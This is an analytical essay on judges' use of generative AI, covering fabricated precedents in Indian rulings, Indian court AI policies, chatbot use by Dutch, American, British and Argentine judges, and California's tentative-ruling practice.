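In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, made a routine ruling in a land dispute. A court-appointed lawyer, known as an advocate commissioner, had inspected the property and filed a report. The defendants asked the judge to strike out the report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used a surveyor as directed. She refused, holding that the report was evidence like any other and that the defendants could challenge it at trial. The four precedents she cited do not exist, and one is dated 1071.

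The defendants took this to the state's High Court, which asked the trial judge to explain. She reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed the cases were genuine, and had been unable to trace them when she later looked. Tilhari (2026), in *Civil Revision Petition No:2487 of 2025*, accepted her explanation and upheld her order. He held that the false citations did not invalidate the order if she had stated the law correctly and applied it correctly to the facts, but that the order would have to be set aside if the tool had led her to a wrong rule or a wrong application. He found two genuine Supreme Court decisions that supported her view of such reports, and noted that the defendants could still cross-examine on this report.

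She may not have checked the precedents because her legal proposition was ordinary. Few judges would look up authority for the idea that a court weighs a report with the rest of the evidence. Some American judges described asking AI only questions whose general answer they already know. This case shows a weakness in that habit, since false authority looks right when the rule it supports is correct.

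The Supreme Court of India took up the defendants' petition, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr*, on 27 February 2026. Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe wrote that the case concerned them because of the process of adjudication, not the result. They said a decision based on fake judgments is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They asked the government's law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to respond, and barred the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report until the petition is decided. LiveLaw reports that at a later hearing the Court urged the Bar Council to form an expert panel on the problem.

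The same two judges laid down a full rule on 2 July 2026, in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh Versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). A bank had asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The tribunal agreed in August 2024, relying on six precedents. The Supreme Court checked them and found that three had citations that did not exist. Two were real cases but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The sixth had a different case's citation, and its quoted paragraph was also invented. The bank swore that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

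An appellate tribunal had listed all six in its opinion and upheld the order. It had an independent reason to uphold it, a clause stating that the guarantee would survive a merger, so it probably saw no need to look up cases that supported the same result.

The Supreme Court of India compared invented precedents to a leak of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. It held that a decision relying on them is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result. The Court set aside both tribunals' orders without taking a view on who should win, and sent the bank's application back for a new decision, preferably within two weeks.

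This leaves no room for Justice Tilhari's test, under which a sound result can stand without the AI's contribution, as with the Cartagena ruling. That test protects a party who deserved to win, but it means the reviewing judge supplies the real reasons afterwards. The Vijayawada defendants lost before the trial judge because she relied on four invented precedents, then lost in the High Court on genuine authorities she had never cited.

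The Supreme Court's rule is easier to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check citations, but it can hurt a party who did nothing wrong. The bank had cited no fake cases and still lost an order that was almost two years old. The clear rule is probably still better, since looking up a citation takes minutes and a more flexible rule would require every appeal court to guess how much an invented case had influenced another judge.

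The Court also limited its ruling to the fault that is easiest to find, which is fake material that someone presents or relies on as precedent. If a judge asks only for decisions that favour her leaning and gets six genuine ones, the Court's ruling does not cover her case, although the losing party may have suffered more than the Vijayawada defendants did. It would not cover ChatGPT's remarks on bail in the Singh order either, because Chitkara did not present them as a precedent.

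The Court was gentler with judges than with lawyers. In July it said that citing unverified AI-generated cases was misconduct for an advocate but "a serious lapse" for a judge, although in February it had called the decision itself misconduct. It told the Bar Council to set up a committee and propose discipline for lawyers, but ordered nothing comparable for judges.

The problem extends to officials who decide disputes outside the courts. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* describes a state tax officer who admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments. On 20 August 2026 the High Court warned tax authorities that breaking the safeguards on AI use would be contempt of court.

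### What the court policies allow

In July 2025, the Kerala High Court issued the first Indian court policy on judges' use of AI. It covers the state's trial-level judges (the "district judiciary") and their staff, clerks and interns. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* sets out the policy's ten guidelines. Judges may not use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment "under any circumstances". They must avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them.

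The policy allows approved tools only for the purpose for which the court supplied them. A judge or a qualified translator must check any translation, and people must supervise scheduling and other administrative uses. Judges must verify every citation, even one from a legal database that uses AI to summarise cases. Judges and staff must attend training and report errors they find in approved tools. *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in a database of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, lists the policy as mandatory and in force, with possible disciplinary action for violations.

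Kerala's courts must keep a detailed audit of every use of AI, recording the tool and how a person verified the output. The guidelines don't mention prompts, so an auditor might not be able to tell that every query was for cases supporting one side. Colombian judges must record their prompts when AI affects a substantive decision. None of Kerala's ten guidelines requires courts to tell the parties that they used AI.

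SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025), a commentary on the policy, warns that a judge who begins scrupulously may come to depend on the convenience, until "review" becomes "mere ratification", which describes automation bias. The ban on using AI "to arrive at" a finding leaves a different gap, because a judge who has already reached a finding and then asks AI for support could say that she did not use AI to arrive at it. The policy does not cover High Court judges such as Chitkara and Sharma. If it did, Chitkara's question would pass this part more easily than Sharma's, though both would have broken the ban on ChatGPT.

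Gujarat's High Court followed with a longer policy, released on 4 April 2026 according to *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026). The policy, reproduced on the tax-law website TaxGuru, bans using AI "directly or indirectly" in any aspect of judicial decision, including applying the law and weighing arguments, and in sorting evidence or summarising testimony. Nobody may use AI to compose a judgment, even if a judge reviews it later. But judges may use it to find precedents, outline a judgment, and improve the language, structure and clarity of a draft, as long as the legal analysis remains their own.

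These provisions are hard to reconcile, and they favour the wrong uses. A judge may use software to make her draft more persuasive, but asking it for the best argument against her draft is arguably using AI to weigh arguments, which the policy forbids. She could still search for contrary precedents, since research is allowed. Asking for an outline before she has decided might also influence her, because the order of the headings can suggest a result.

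Gujarat's rule on records is better in one respect. When someone uses AI to prepare a research note or memo for the judge, the responsible officer must document this in the record, and assistants must tell the judge. A judge who knows that AI wrote the memo has a reason to go back to the briefs. The policy treats any violation as misconduct.

News Arena India reports that later that month, the chief justice of Chitkara's court barred trial judges from using AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, to write judgments or do legal research, and threatened action against anyone who disobeyed.

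| Instrument | Status | Judges and courts covered | Research and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala policy, July 2025 | In force | District judiciary | Approved tools only; no AI-made findings or judgments |
| Gujarat policy, April 2026 | In force until revised | Judicial officers; High Court judges not named | Research, outlines and polishing allowed; composing judgments banned |
| Punjab and Haryana instruction, April 2026 | Issued as a binding instruction | Judicial officers in the district courts | Both banned |
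| Supreme Court regulations, June 2026 | Draft | All courts and tribunals | Research and summaries allowed, with approval and supervision for most uses |

The Supreme Court's draft regulations would be the first to cover the whole country. The Court published them on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 20 June, then extended the deadline (Supreme Court of India, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, still called the regulations a draft on 24 November. Justice Narasimha, who sat in both fake-precedent cases, heads the committee that wrote the draft, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*.

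*Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that the draft bars AI from predicting reoffending, deciding bail eligibility or judging witnesses' credibility. Parties and lawyers who use AI to prepare pleadings or evidence would have to disclose it and explain how much it helped, and courts could ask which system they used and how they checked the output. A litigant facing a judge like Chitkara or Sharma would need the same information from the judge.

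The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the draft's central prohibition, that no judicial outcome may come from "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" or "solely" from AI-generated material. This would stop a judge from letting AI decide a case, but not from deciding it herself, asking AI to confirm her decision, and becoming too sure of it to listen at the hearing.

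## Cases from the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Argentina

A month after the Manipur ruling, a Dutch judge also took facts from ChatGPT, to calculate what one household owed its neighbour. Judges elsewhere have asked chatbots what a word means or what is common knowledge, used software to summarise the parties' papers, and issued rulings with AI-written passages that nobody had checked. What a judge uses the software for affects whether the parties can respond to its output.

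### Facts from outside the record

In a Dutch case, a solar panel owner sought compensation, saying that an extension on his neighbours' roof had made his panels 77% less profitable. According to *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* (2025), a case summary by the law firm CMS, a subdistrict judge at the Gelderland court used ChatGPT to estimate how long the panels would last and what their electricity was worth. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*, a Dutch article on AI in the civil courts, notes that the judge disclosed in the judgment of 7 June 2024 that the electricity price was based partly on ChatGPT.

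Both figures affect the amount owed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extension reduced the panels' output by 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth 30 cents each, and that the panels were ten years old. Lifespans of 25 and 30 years would both look plausible in a chatbot's answer. At 25 years, the owner loses 15 years of that output, worth €4,500. At 30 years, he loses 20 years of it, worth €6,000.

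If an expert witness had supplied the figures, the neighbours could have asked whether this make of panel lasts that long and whether its output falls with age. They could also have argued for valuing the power at the lower rate that suppliers pay for surplus electricity. A party who first sees the figures in the judgment can raise these points only by appealing, which may cost more than the disputed sum. The figures may well be right for solar panels in general, but the parties had information about this particular roof that ChatGPT lacked.

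Courts can usually rely without proof on facts that everyone knows, but few people know how long a solar panel lasts. Jacobs, in *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict*, reports that many experts in AI and law questioned whether the judge had acted responsibly. The word "partly" offers some defence because the judge may have had better sources, but the judge should then have cited those. As in Manipur, asking both sides for comments would have solved most of the problem, ideally before the figures could anchor the judge.

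### The meaning of a word

Judges have more freedom with the meaning of ordinary words, which they have long looked up for themselves in dictionaries. One such word was "landscaping", in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a case before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After an injury on the trampoline, his insurer refused to defend him, and the two disputed whether the job counted as landscaping under his policy.

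Judge Kevin Newsom voted for the insurer but wrote separately to propose that courts consider asking language models about ordinary meaning. He knew the proposal would sound radical. EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces the part of his opinion where he wrote that "having thought the unthinkable, I've said the unsayable". A decent argument for the idea is that a language model has learned from an enormous amount of everyday writing, whereas a dictionary gives a few senses that its editors chose.

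Someone has to describe the job to the model, and an accurate description can still favor one side. The question about Snell's work could be "Is installing a trampoline landscaping?" or "Is digging a pit and building a retaining wall in a garden landscaping?", and the first wording would be much better for his insurer.

Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that AI programs suggested the work was landscaping and that the judges believed otherwise. This overstates the disagreement. As Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* explains, Snell lost because he had denied on his insurance application that he built recreational or playground equipment. The chatbots' answers about "landscaping" had no bearing on that ground. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies* notes that Newsom joined the majority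 in full, so he could publish an answer that favoured the losing side without having to reconsider his vote. He still deserves some credit for printing it, as Justice Chitkara does for printing ChatGPT's remarks on bail, but neither judge had to choose between the chatbot's answer and his own result.

Newsom discussed language models in a second concurrence that year, in *United States v. Deleon*. Policyholder Pulse quotes him as believing, "perhaps more so with each interaction", that they can help with questions of ordinary meaning.

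### Common knowledge and a dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), two judges on opposite sides of a District of Columbia Court of Appeals case used ChatGPT. On 4 September 2023, when the temperature in Washington reached 98°F (37°C), Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car with all four windows open three to five inches. She was gone for about an hour and twenty minutes. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog about halfway through Ross's absence. A trial judge sitting without a jury convicted Ross of animal cruelty.

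Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car. An animal control officer testified that the dog, Cinnamon, "looked fine" when he arrived, but also that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal". Judge Shanker, writing for two of the three appeal judges, held that the prosecution needed evidence specific to this dog and this car and could not rely on common knowledge instead. The court ordered an acquittal. Judge Deahl dissented. He thought it was common knowledge that such a long stay in such heat would probably harm a dog, and he asked ChatGPT about it.

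Deahl also asked about the facts of *Jordan*, a 1970 decision in which the same court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd out in the cold. The majority replied with a question about *Long*, a 2017 decision that a jury could not find a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid to be worth $1,000 without evidence of, for example, its mileage. Deahl himself then asked ChatGPT about the Dodge.

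| Who asked | Question, condensed | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F with the windows down a few inches? | Yes, very harmful |
| Deahl | Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | It depends on the dog's health, coat, shelter and other factors |
| Majority | How much was a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid without serious dents worth in 2012? | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 |
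| Deahl | Was a working 2002 Intrepid worth more than $1,000 in 2012, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Probably worth more, but certainty depends on mileage, condition and the market |
| Deahl | Does leaving a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F create a strong likelihood of harm, beyond a reasonable doubt? | Yes |

Deahl's first question was a fair summary of the case as he saw it, but it did not mention shade, which the judges disagreed about. Shanker thought police footage seemed to show the car under a tree, which could have kept it cooler than the street. Deahl thought the windscreen faced directly into the sun, and he attached stills from the video to support this. The question favours one side whether or not it mentions shade. Deahl also left out the officer's remark that the dog looked fine, which was the majority's best evidence, and the panting visible on video, which helped his own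 argument.

Deahl's comparison with *Jordan* is also flawed. He asked about "a dog" in the heat but "a German shepherd" in the cold, and naming a breed with a thick coat makes an answer about breeds and coats more likely. The wording fit *Jordan*, which did depend on what some breeds can stand, but ChatGPT's second answer may be more cautious partly because the question was more specific. Deahl could have made the first question more specific too, by saying that Cinnamon was a poodle cross with dense curly hair.

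The majority's question about the Dodge invited a falsely confident answer, since asking what a car was worth normally produces a price. ChatGPT's lowest figure was three times the amount that the court had found unproved in *Long*, and the majority took this as a reason to distrust its confident answer about dogs. Deahl showed that ChatGPT no longer gave a confident answer about the car when he asked about reasonable doubt. He then asked about the dog in the same terms and still got a yes. This is the best evidence in the exchange that the answer about the dog did not depend on phrasing, although the reworded question, as he reports it, mentioned neither the shade nor the open windows.

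Deahl also had each of his three law clerks put the first question to ChatGPT, and every answer began with an unequivocal yes. Repeating the same question shows how much the answers vary by chance, but not whether the wording slants them. To test for that, he could have asked once as the defence would, describing a shaded car, four open windows and a dog that looked fine after 40 minutes, and once as the prosecution would, describing sun on the windscreen and a panting dog. A yes to both would have strengthened his case against the majority.

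Neither side relied heavily on the chatbot. Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could also identify niobium as the forty-first element. He treated its answer only as some evidence that his belief was true. Yet he concluded that the answers matched his own common sense "perfectly", and the Cartagena judge had also cited such a match to justify using ChatGPT's text. The match gives Deahl's common sense some support if he asked in order to test it, but less if he used the same common sense to choose the facts in the question.

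The majority did some outside research without AI. Shanker cited a government web page which says that air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than air above nearby blacktop, and calculated that Ross's car might have been at a comfortable 73°F. The page is about landscaping and is weak support for that estimate. But Shanker expressed no view on whether the estimate was accurate and said that testing at trial might have debunked it, caveats that the Dutch judge's figures also needed. He used it only to show how common sense can go wrong.

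Judge Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about AI. He praised both colleagues for using ChatGPT to "aid the judicial mind" without handing the decision over to it. That seems right about the court as a whole, because each side published its questions and Deahl could rerun the majority's and expose its weakness. It is less clearly right about either side alone, because neither reported asking anything that might have damaged its own position. It took a colleague who disagreed to do that, and a trial judge has no such colleague. The lawyers could have done it too, but they had only filed briefs, and nothing in the opinions suggests that anyone showed them the exchange before the decision.

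### Summaries in a British tax case

Howard worried more about leaks than about slanted questions. His court names the judges on a case only a week before argument, so a judge who uploads the briefs to a public chatbot before then could reveal that she is one of them. A secure tool avoids this problem, and a British judge soon described working with AI in a court system that provides one.

Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) as apparently the first published British decision of its kind. Eleven taxpayers disputed about £15 million in tax on gains made through offshore trusts. They asked the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) to make HMRC, the tax authority, hand over five categories of documents. Judge Christopher McNall decided the request from five written submissions, without a hearing.

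At the end of his decision, McNall disclosed that he had used AI, "principally" to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as first drafts and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did no legal research with AI, and he wrote that the weighing of the arguments had been "entirely mine". He considered the case suitable for AI because he had no witnesses to hear and didn't have to judge anyone's honesty. He didn't name the product, but he cited judicial guidance that directs judges to a private version of Microsoft's Copilot.

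This is much safer than asking the software for facts, because the parties had written everything it summarised and had already answered each other's arguments. The remaining risk is omission, because a judge who compares each statement in a summary with the source catches false statements but can miss an argument that the summary leaves out. If she reads the summary first, its emphasis may also influence how she reads the submissions, as a clerk's memo would.

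McNall's reasons suggest that he went back to the submissions. He noticed that the taxpayers had said HMRC's internal papers "may" be significant, not that they would be. He also departed from what both sides wanted. He ordered HMRC to search again and to hand over a narrower set of letters than the taxpayers had requested, refused the taxpayers the internal papers, and described part of this as a middle course. But a good summary could have supplied the same details, and he published neither the summaries nor his prompts. His word "principally" also allows for uses that he did not describe.

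McNall noted that judges generally don't have to reveal their preparatory work. By revealing his, he gave the taxpayers a reason to check whether he had missed one of their points. The losing side normally gets no such reason when a judge relies on a clerk's memo.

### Three American orders with false citations or facts

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found serious errors in them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was responsible. They answered that October in letters to the office that administers the federal courts.

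The first ruling came from Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Neals (2025) blamed a law school intern, who had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. This broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Neals wrote that his staff then mistakenly entered an early draft in the public record before the usual review. The draft appeared on 30 June, and defence counsel pointed out the errors on 22 July.

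The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists those errors. Neals had attributed inaccurate quotations to the defendants and attributed other quotations to decisions that did not contain them. He had also cited cases for the court's refusal to dismiss the claim when the court had dismissed it. That last error is harder to catch than an invented case, because someone who looks up the citation will find a real decision and has to read it to see that the court ruled the other way.

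On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who appeared nowhere in the file. He replaced it three days later, after the state's lawyers asked for corrections. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the court record.

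Wingate had dismissed the mistakes as "clerical". In his letter, he explained that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. That explanation is hard to accept for the misquoted law. A judge who blocks a statute is ruling on its words, so misquoting them is close to an error in the core reasoning, even if the result stays the same.

The two letters reveal little about whether agreement with the result weakened the checking. Neals and Wingate both wrote that the review had not taken place, so there was no check that agreement could have weakened. Neither said whether he had chosen the result before the software was used, or whether he had read the draft. The letters are also weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, because both contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed" and share other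 nearly identical passages.

The errors are a little more informative. Naming four people who had nothing to do with the case helped neither side, so the judge's leaning can't explain why his chambers missed the mistake. More probably, nobody read the order carefully. The misreported outcomes in the CorMedix ruling all helped the investors who were suing. A reviewer who favoured the investors might have let them through, but an intern who asked ChatGPT for cases that survived a motion to dismiss could have produced the same errors.

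Comparing the withdrawn rulings with their replacements might show how much depended on the errors, but both judges took the originals off the public record and refused Grassley's request to restore them. They said they did not want anyone to rely on a flawed text, though a prominent warning on the first page could have prevented that. The Mississippi original survives as an exhibit to a later motion. Neals did not say in his letter whether his final opinion reached the same result as the draft.

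Neals has since put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain by embracing the technology. It is also unclear how much a written ban adds, since the intern had already ignored two bans. Wingate's remedy addresses false citations more directly. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case and attach it. The printouts would expose an invented case immediately, and a misreported outcome if the reviewer reads them.

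In a Georgia divorce case, the false citations came from one of the parties. Nimat Shahid asked the trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had notified her of the case only by publication, but the court refused. Freed (2025) explains in *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI* that the husband's lawyer had cited fictitious cases and the judge included two of them in the order denying her request. According to FindLaw, Shahid's lawyer pointed this out on appeal and argued that the order was "void on its face".

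The husband's lawyer responded with a brief that contained more fake citations. Mealey's *Georgia Court Imposes $2,500 Sanction After Fake Cites In Briefing* (2025) counts twelve in the brief and, separately, one that misstated the law on lawyers' fees in appeals. It notes that the appeal judges considered AI only a possible cause. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500.

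This case is a warning against relying too much on adversarial procedure. Shahid's side had a chance to answer the husband's cases before the trial judge ruled, a chance the insurer in Cartagena never had with ChatGPT's answers, but the fake cases still got through. The trial judge may have been quicker to trust cases that supported the ruling, or may have trusted a lawyer's citations as busy judges often do. The record doesn't show which. Eleven days after the appeal decision, another Georgia trial judge issued the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025). It covers both briefs and proposed orders, the draft rulings that lawyers write for a judge to sign.

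In all three American cases, the errors came to light because of lawyers for the side they hurt. That was likely however careful the chambers had been, since the side hurt by a citation has the most reason to check it. It also makes the known cases a poor sample, because a litigant who has no lawyer or can't afford to appeal may lose because of a fabricated citation without anyone finding out.

### A chatbot's line in an Argentine conviction

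In Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, neither party noticed that the judge had used AI. A burglar had broken a window in November 2023 and taken 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The prosecution relied mainly on footage from nearby security cameras. A police inspector recognised the defendant in it, and a forensic expert compared it with photographs of him and his car. The defence argued that nobody had shown proper records of how police obtained the footage, that the expert had not worked on the date given in the notice, and that many people in Esquel would resemble the man on camera. On 4 June 2025 the judge, whom a press report in the AI Incident Database (2025) names as Carlos Rogelio Richeri, sentenced the defendant to two and a half years in prison.

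The appeal judges found the problem while looking for Richeri's answer to the defence's challenges to the footage and the expert's report. He had rejected those challenges in part IV of his judgment, and just above that part was a line that reads, in translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The judges quoted the line in the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), and Judge Estefanía remarked that without it the court would never have discovered that he had used AI.

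Judge Zacchino found a worse error in the same part. Richeri had described the footage as "presented and reproduced" at the trial, but the prosecution had never played it there. This mattered because the defence was complaining on appeal that the judge had convicted without seeing the video.

The order of events is clearer than in most of these cases. Richeri announced the guilty verdict aloud at the end of the trial, mentioned the two challenges only briefly, and gave his full reasons later in writing. He therefore probably used the chatbot on part IV after publicly committing himself to the result, when an answer that favoured the defence would have been very awkward. "Re-edited" implies that an earlier version existed. He may have written it himself, but this is not known because he disclosed neither the tool nor the prompt.

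Richeri may have signed the false statement because he did not reread part IV at all, rather than because it supported his verdict. That explanation is simpler because it also covers the chatbot's note about copying and pasting, which he signed even though it did not support the verdict.

On 15 October 2025 the appeal judges annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Estefanía reasoned that Richeri had apparently entered the names of people in the case, that he had plainly not reviewed the output properly, and that nobody could trace his reasoning without knowing what he had asked for. She thought it probable that he had delegated the decision. She also held that judges must record their use of AI in the judgment, although the provincial guidelines she quoted do not expressly say so. The guidelines require human review, confidentiality and a human decision.

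The prosecutors appealed, and the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, restored the conviction on 13 March 2026, at least for now. The judges held in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that the guidelines bind judges but that breaking them does not by itself invalidate a ruling. Annulment requires substantial harm to a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party. They also held that an appeal court reviews a judge's stated reasons, not how he arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, so he does not have to account for the materials he used or rejected.

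There are good reasons for this view. Courts don't ask which textbook a judge consulted or what her clerk advised, and a rule that punished every undisclosed query would mostly catch judges who forgot to delete a line. But such accidents can reveal problems. In the Colombian criminal case with the uploaded draft, the defence found a complete 18-year sentence in the digital file before closing arguments, according to El Cronista. Secrecy also hurts the losing party. In Chubut, the defendant has no right to know whether Richeri asked the chatbot to assess the challenges or just to reject them. In Colombia, Richeri would have had to record his prompt, and the defendant could have seen it.

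Under its own test, the Superior Tribunal should have addressed the video. It said that review should examine a judge's stated reasons, and Richeri's include a false description of the trial, but the Tribunal did not mention this error. It sent the defence's appeal to a new panel, which may consider only the objections the defence has already raised, including that the prosecution never played the video.

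## Tentative rulings in California and the software that now drafts them

Civil judges in many California counties publish their tentative rulings, usually the afternoon before the hearing, so that lawyers can challenge them. In Chubut, by contrast, the only sign of how the judge had prepared his reasons was a line he forgot to delete. Since February 2026, the Los Angeles court where the practice of publishing tentative rulings began has been testing software that drafts them. Long before the software existed, judges and lawyers there were arguing about whether a draft makes a judge's view harder to change, and two appeal courts collected some figures.

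### How a tentative ruling becomes final

Judge Shirley Hufstedler began issuing tentative rulings in the mid-1960s, in the department of the Los Angeles Superior Court that heard "law and motion" matters, the requests lawyers make to a judge outside the trial. Hufstedler knew of no other judge who did this, according to Konik's *Tentative Rulings in California Trial Courts*. She generally set out her analysis, the main authorities and a provisional result, and in close cases she listed questions for the lawyers. Other judges copied her informally before California adopted a statewide rule in 1992.

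The California Rules of Court's current *Rule 3.1308. Tentative rulings* (2026) does not require judges to issue tentative rulings. A trial court that offers them on civil motions must normally follow one of two procedures. Under the first, the court makes the ruling available by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing. Anyone who wants to argue must notify the court and all other parties by 4 p.m., contacting the other parties by telephone or in person. If nobody does so and the judge has not asked for argument, the tentative ruling becomes the court's ruling. Under the second procedure, the parties need not give notice, and the tentative ruling does not become final until the hearing.

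The first procedure can be harsh. Konik points out that a lawyer may have one hour to find the ruling, understand it, consult the client and notify everyone. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord, the landlord asks the judge to throw out half of her claim, and the court posts its tentative ruling online at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. If the tenant's lawyer is in another courtroom until 4:30, the tenant loses the right to argue on Wednesday, even if the ruling misreads the lease.

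When Konik surveyed the state's 58 counties for his 2014 article, 35 issued tentative rulings on civil motions, and 25 had adopted the first procedure. Los Angeles appeared to follow the second, though practice could vary between departments, so a lawyer there who misses an afternoon deadline can usually still argue. But if both sides accept the tentative ruling without argument, the judge can adopt it unchanged.

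The rulings also varied widely in how much they told the parties. Konik collected 3,288 of them from 30 counties. The average was 312 words, half were under 142, and 36 were one word long. Rulings averaged about 25 words in Kern County, 366 in Los Angeles and 1,172 in El Dorado. A lawyer who reads only "denied" knows that she is losing but not which of her arguments failed, so the ruling helps her little more than no ruling would.

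### Does writing a draft lock the judge in?

In 1975 Robert Thompson, a California appeal judge, urged the state's appeal courts to copy Hufstedler. Hummels, in *Distributing Draft Decisions Before Oral Argument on Appeal*, quotes Thompson's remark that at judges' meetings the idea was "as welcomed as a porcupine at a dog show". One objection was that sending out a draft would "freeze a panel into a position from which it cannot be swayed". Thompson thought the objections were either wrong or outweighed by the benefits. But he later wrote, with John Oakley, that once a court has reached even a tentative conclusion, lawyers have to change judges' minds rather than persuade open ones. William Rehnquist, a former chief justice of the United States, observed that people tend to become more committed to a view once they have written it down.

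The usual reply is that the risk comes from writing a draft, not from showing it to the parties. The Arizona Court of Appeals in Tucson used drafts internally for years before it began giving them to the parties in 1982. One Tucson lawyer told Hummels that the judges used to hold something and read from it during argument, so everyone knew there was a draft. The lawyers were already arguing against it but couldn't see it. Thomas Hollenhorst, who sat on the California appeal court in Riverside and championed tentative opinions there, thought that showing them made judges more willing to change. He told Hummels that "you can't stand there as somebody is taking the opinion apart" and then issue the same opinion if the criticism is right.

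This is convincing for judges who would have written a draft anyway. It is less convincing for judges who would otherwise have gone into the hearing with notes and an impression, because they write a draft only in order to show it. Konik observes that a court that adopts tentative rulings effectively forces its judges to decide each issue before argument. Deciding early also has advantages. A prepared judge asks better questions, and Rehnquist dismissed the open mind of an unprepared judge as "the open-mindedness of ignorance, not of impartiality".

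Publication may also make a judge defensive, since she would have to admit any mistake in public. Hummels concedes this but answers that in Tucson only one of the three judges wrote the draft, so the other two had no personal stake in it. That answer doesn't apply to a trial court, where the judge sits alone.

### How often argument changed the result

Hummels gathered figures from appeal courts that compared their drafts with their final decisions.

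| Court and period | Parties saw the draft? | Cases | Outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Court of Appeals, Tucson, 1986 | Yes | 148 civil cases | 5% |
| Arizona Court of Appeals, Tucson, 2002 | Yes | 34 | 4 (about 12%) |
| California Court of Appeal, Riverside, 1993–94 | Yes | 114 argued cases | 4 (3.5%) |
| Another division of the California Court of Appeal, 1993–94 | No | 122 | 1 (0.82%) |

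Only the California study had a comparison group. For eight months, Hollenhorst's court and another division tracked cases in which someone had requested oral argument. Both wrote draft opinions before argument, but the other division kept its drafts private. Hollenhorst concluded that there were "clearly more changes" where lawyers had seen the draft.

Five changed outcomes are too few to justify "clearly." If showing the draft made no difference, a split at least as unlikely as this one would occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p about 0.2). Hollenhorst's court also substantially rewrote nine opinions, compared with three in the comparison court. If all nine came from argued cases, p is about 0.08, which is more suggestive. But deciding what counts as a substantial rewrite is partly subjective, and the two courts had different judges and cases.

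The number of waivers makes the result even harder to interpret. Hollenhorst's court sent out 192 drafts, and the parties waived oral argument in 78 of those cases. If they mostly waived hopeless arguments, the remaining 114 cases were unusually promising, and 3.5% overstates the effect of argument. Measured against all 192 drafts, and assuming that no outcome changed without argument, the rate is 2.1%. But the letter sent with the draft may have discouraged some parties who had a good point, in which case the study missed changes that argument would have produced.

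A low rate of change is also hard to interpret, even in a large sample. The comparison court's judges may have changed only one outcome because they were committed to their tentative rulings, or because they had read the briefs carefully and were right in the other 121 cases. To tell which explanation is correct, someone would have to find out how many drafts were wrong, and neither court tried to.

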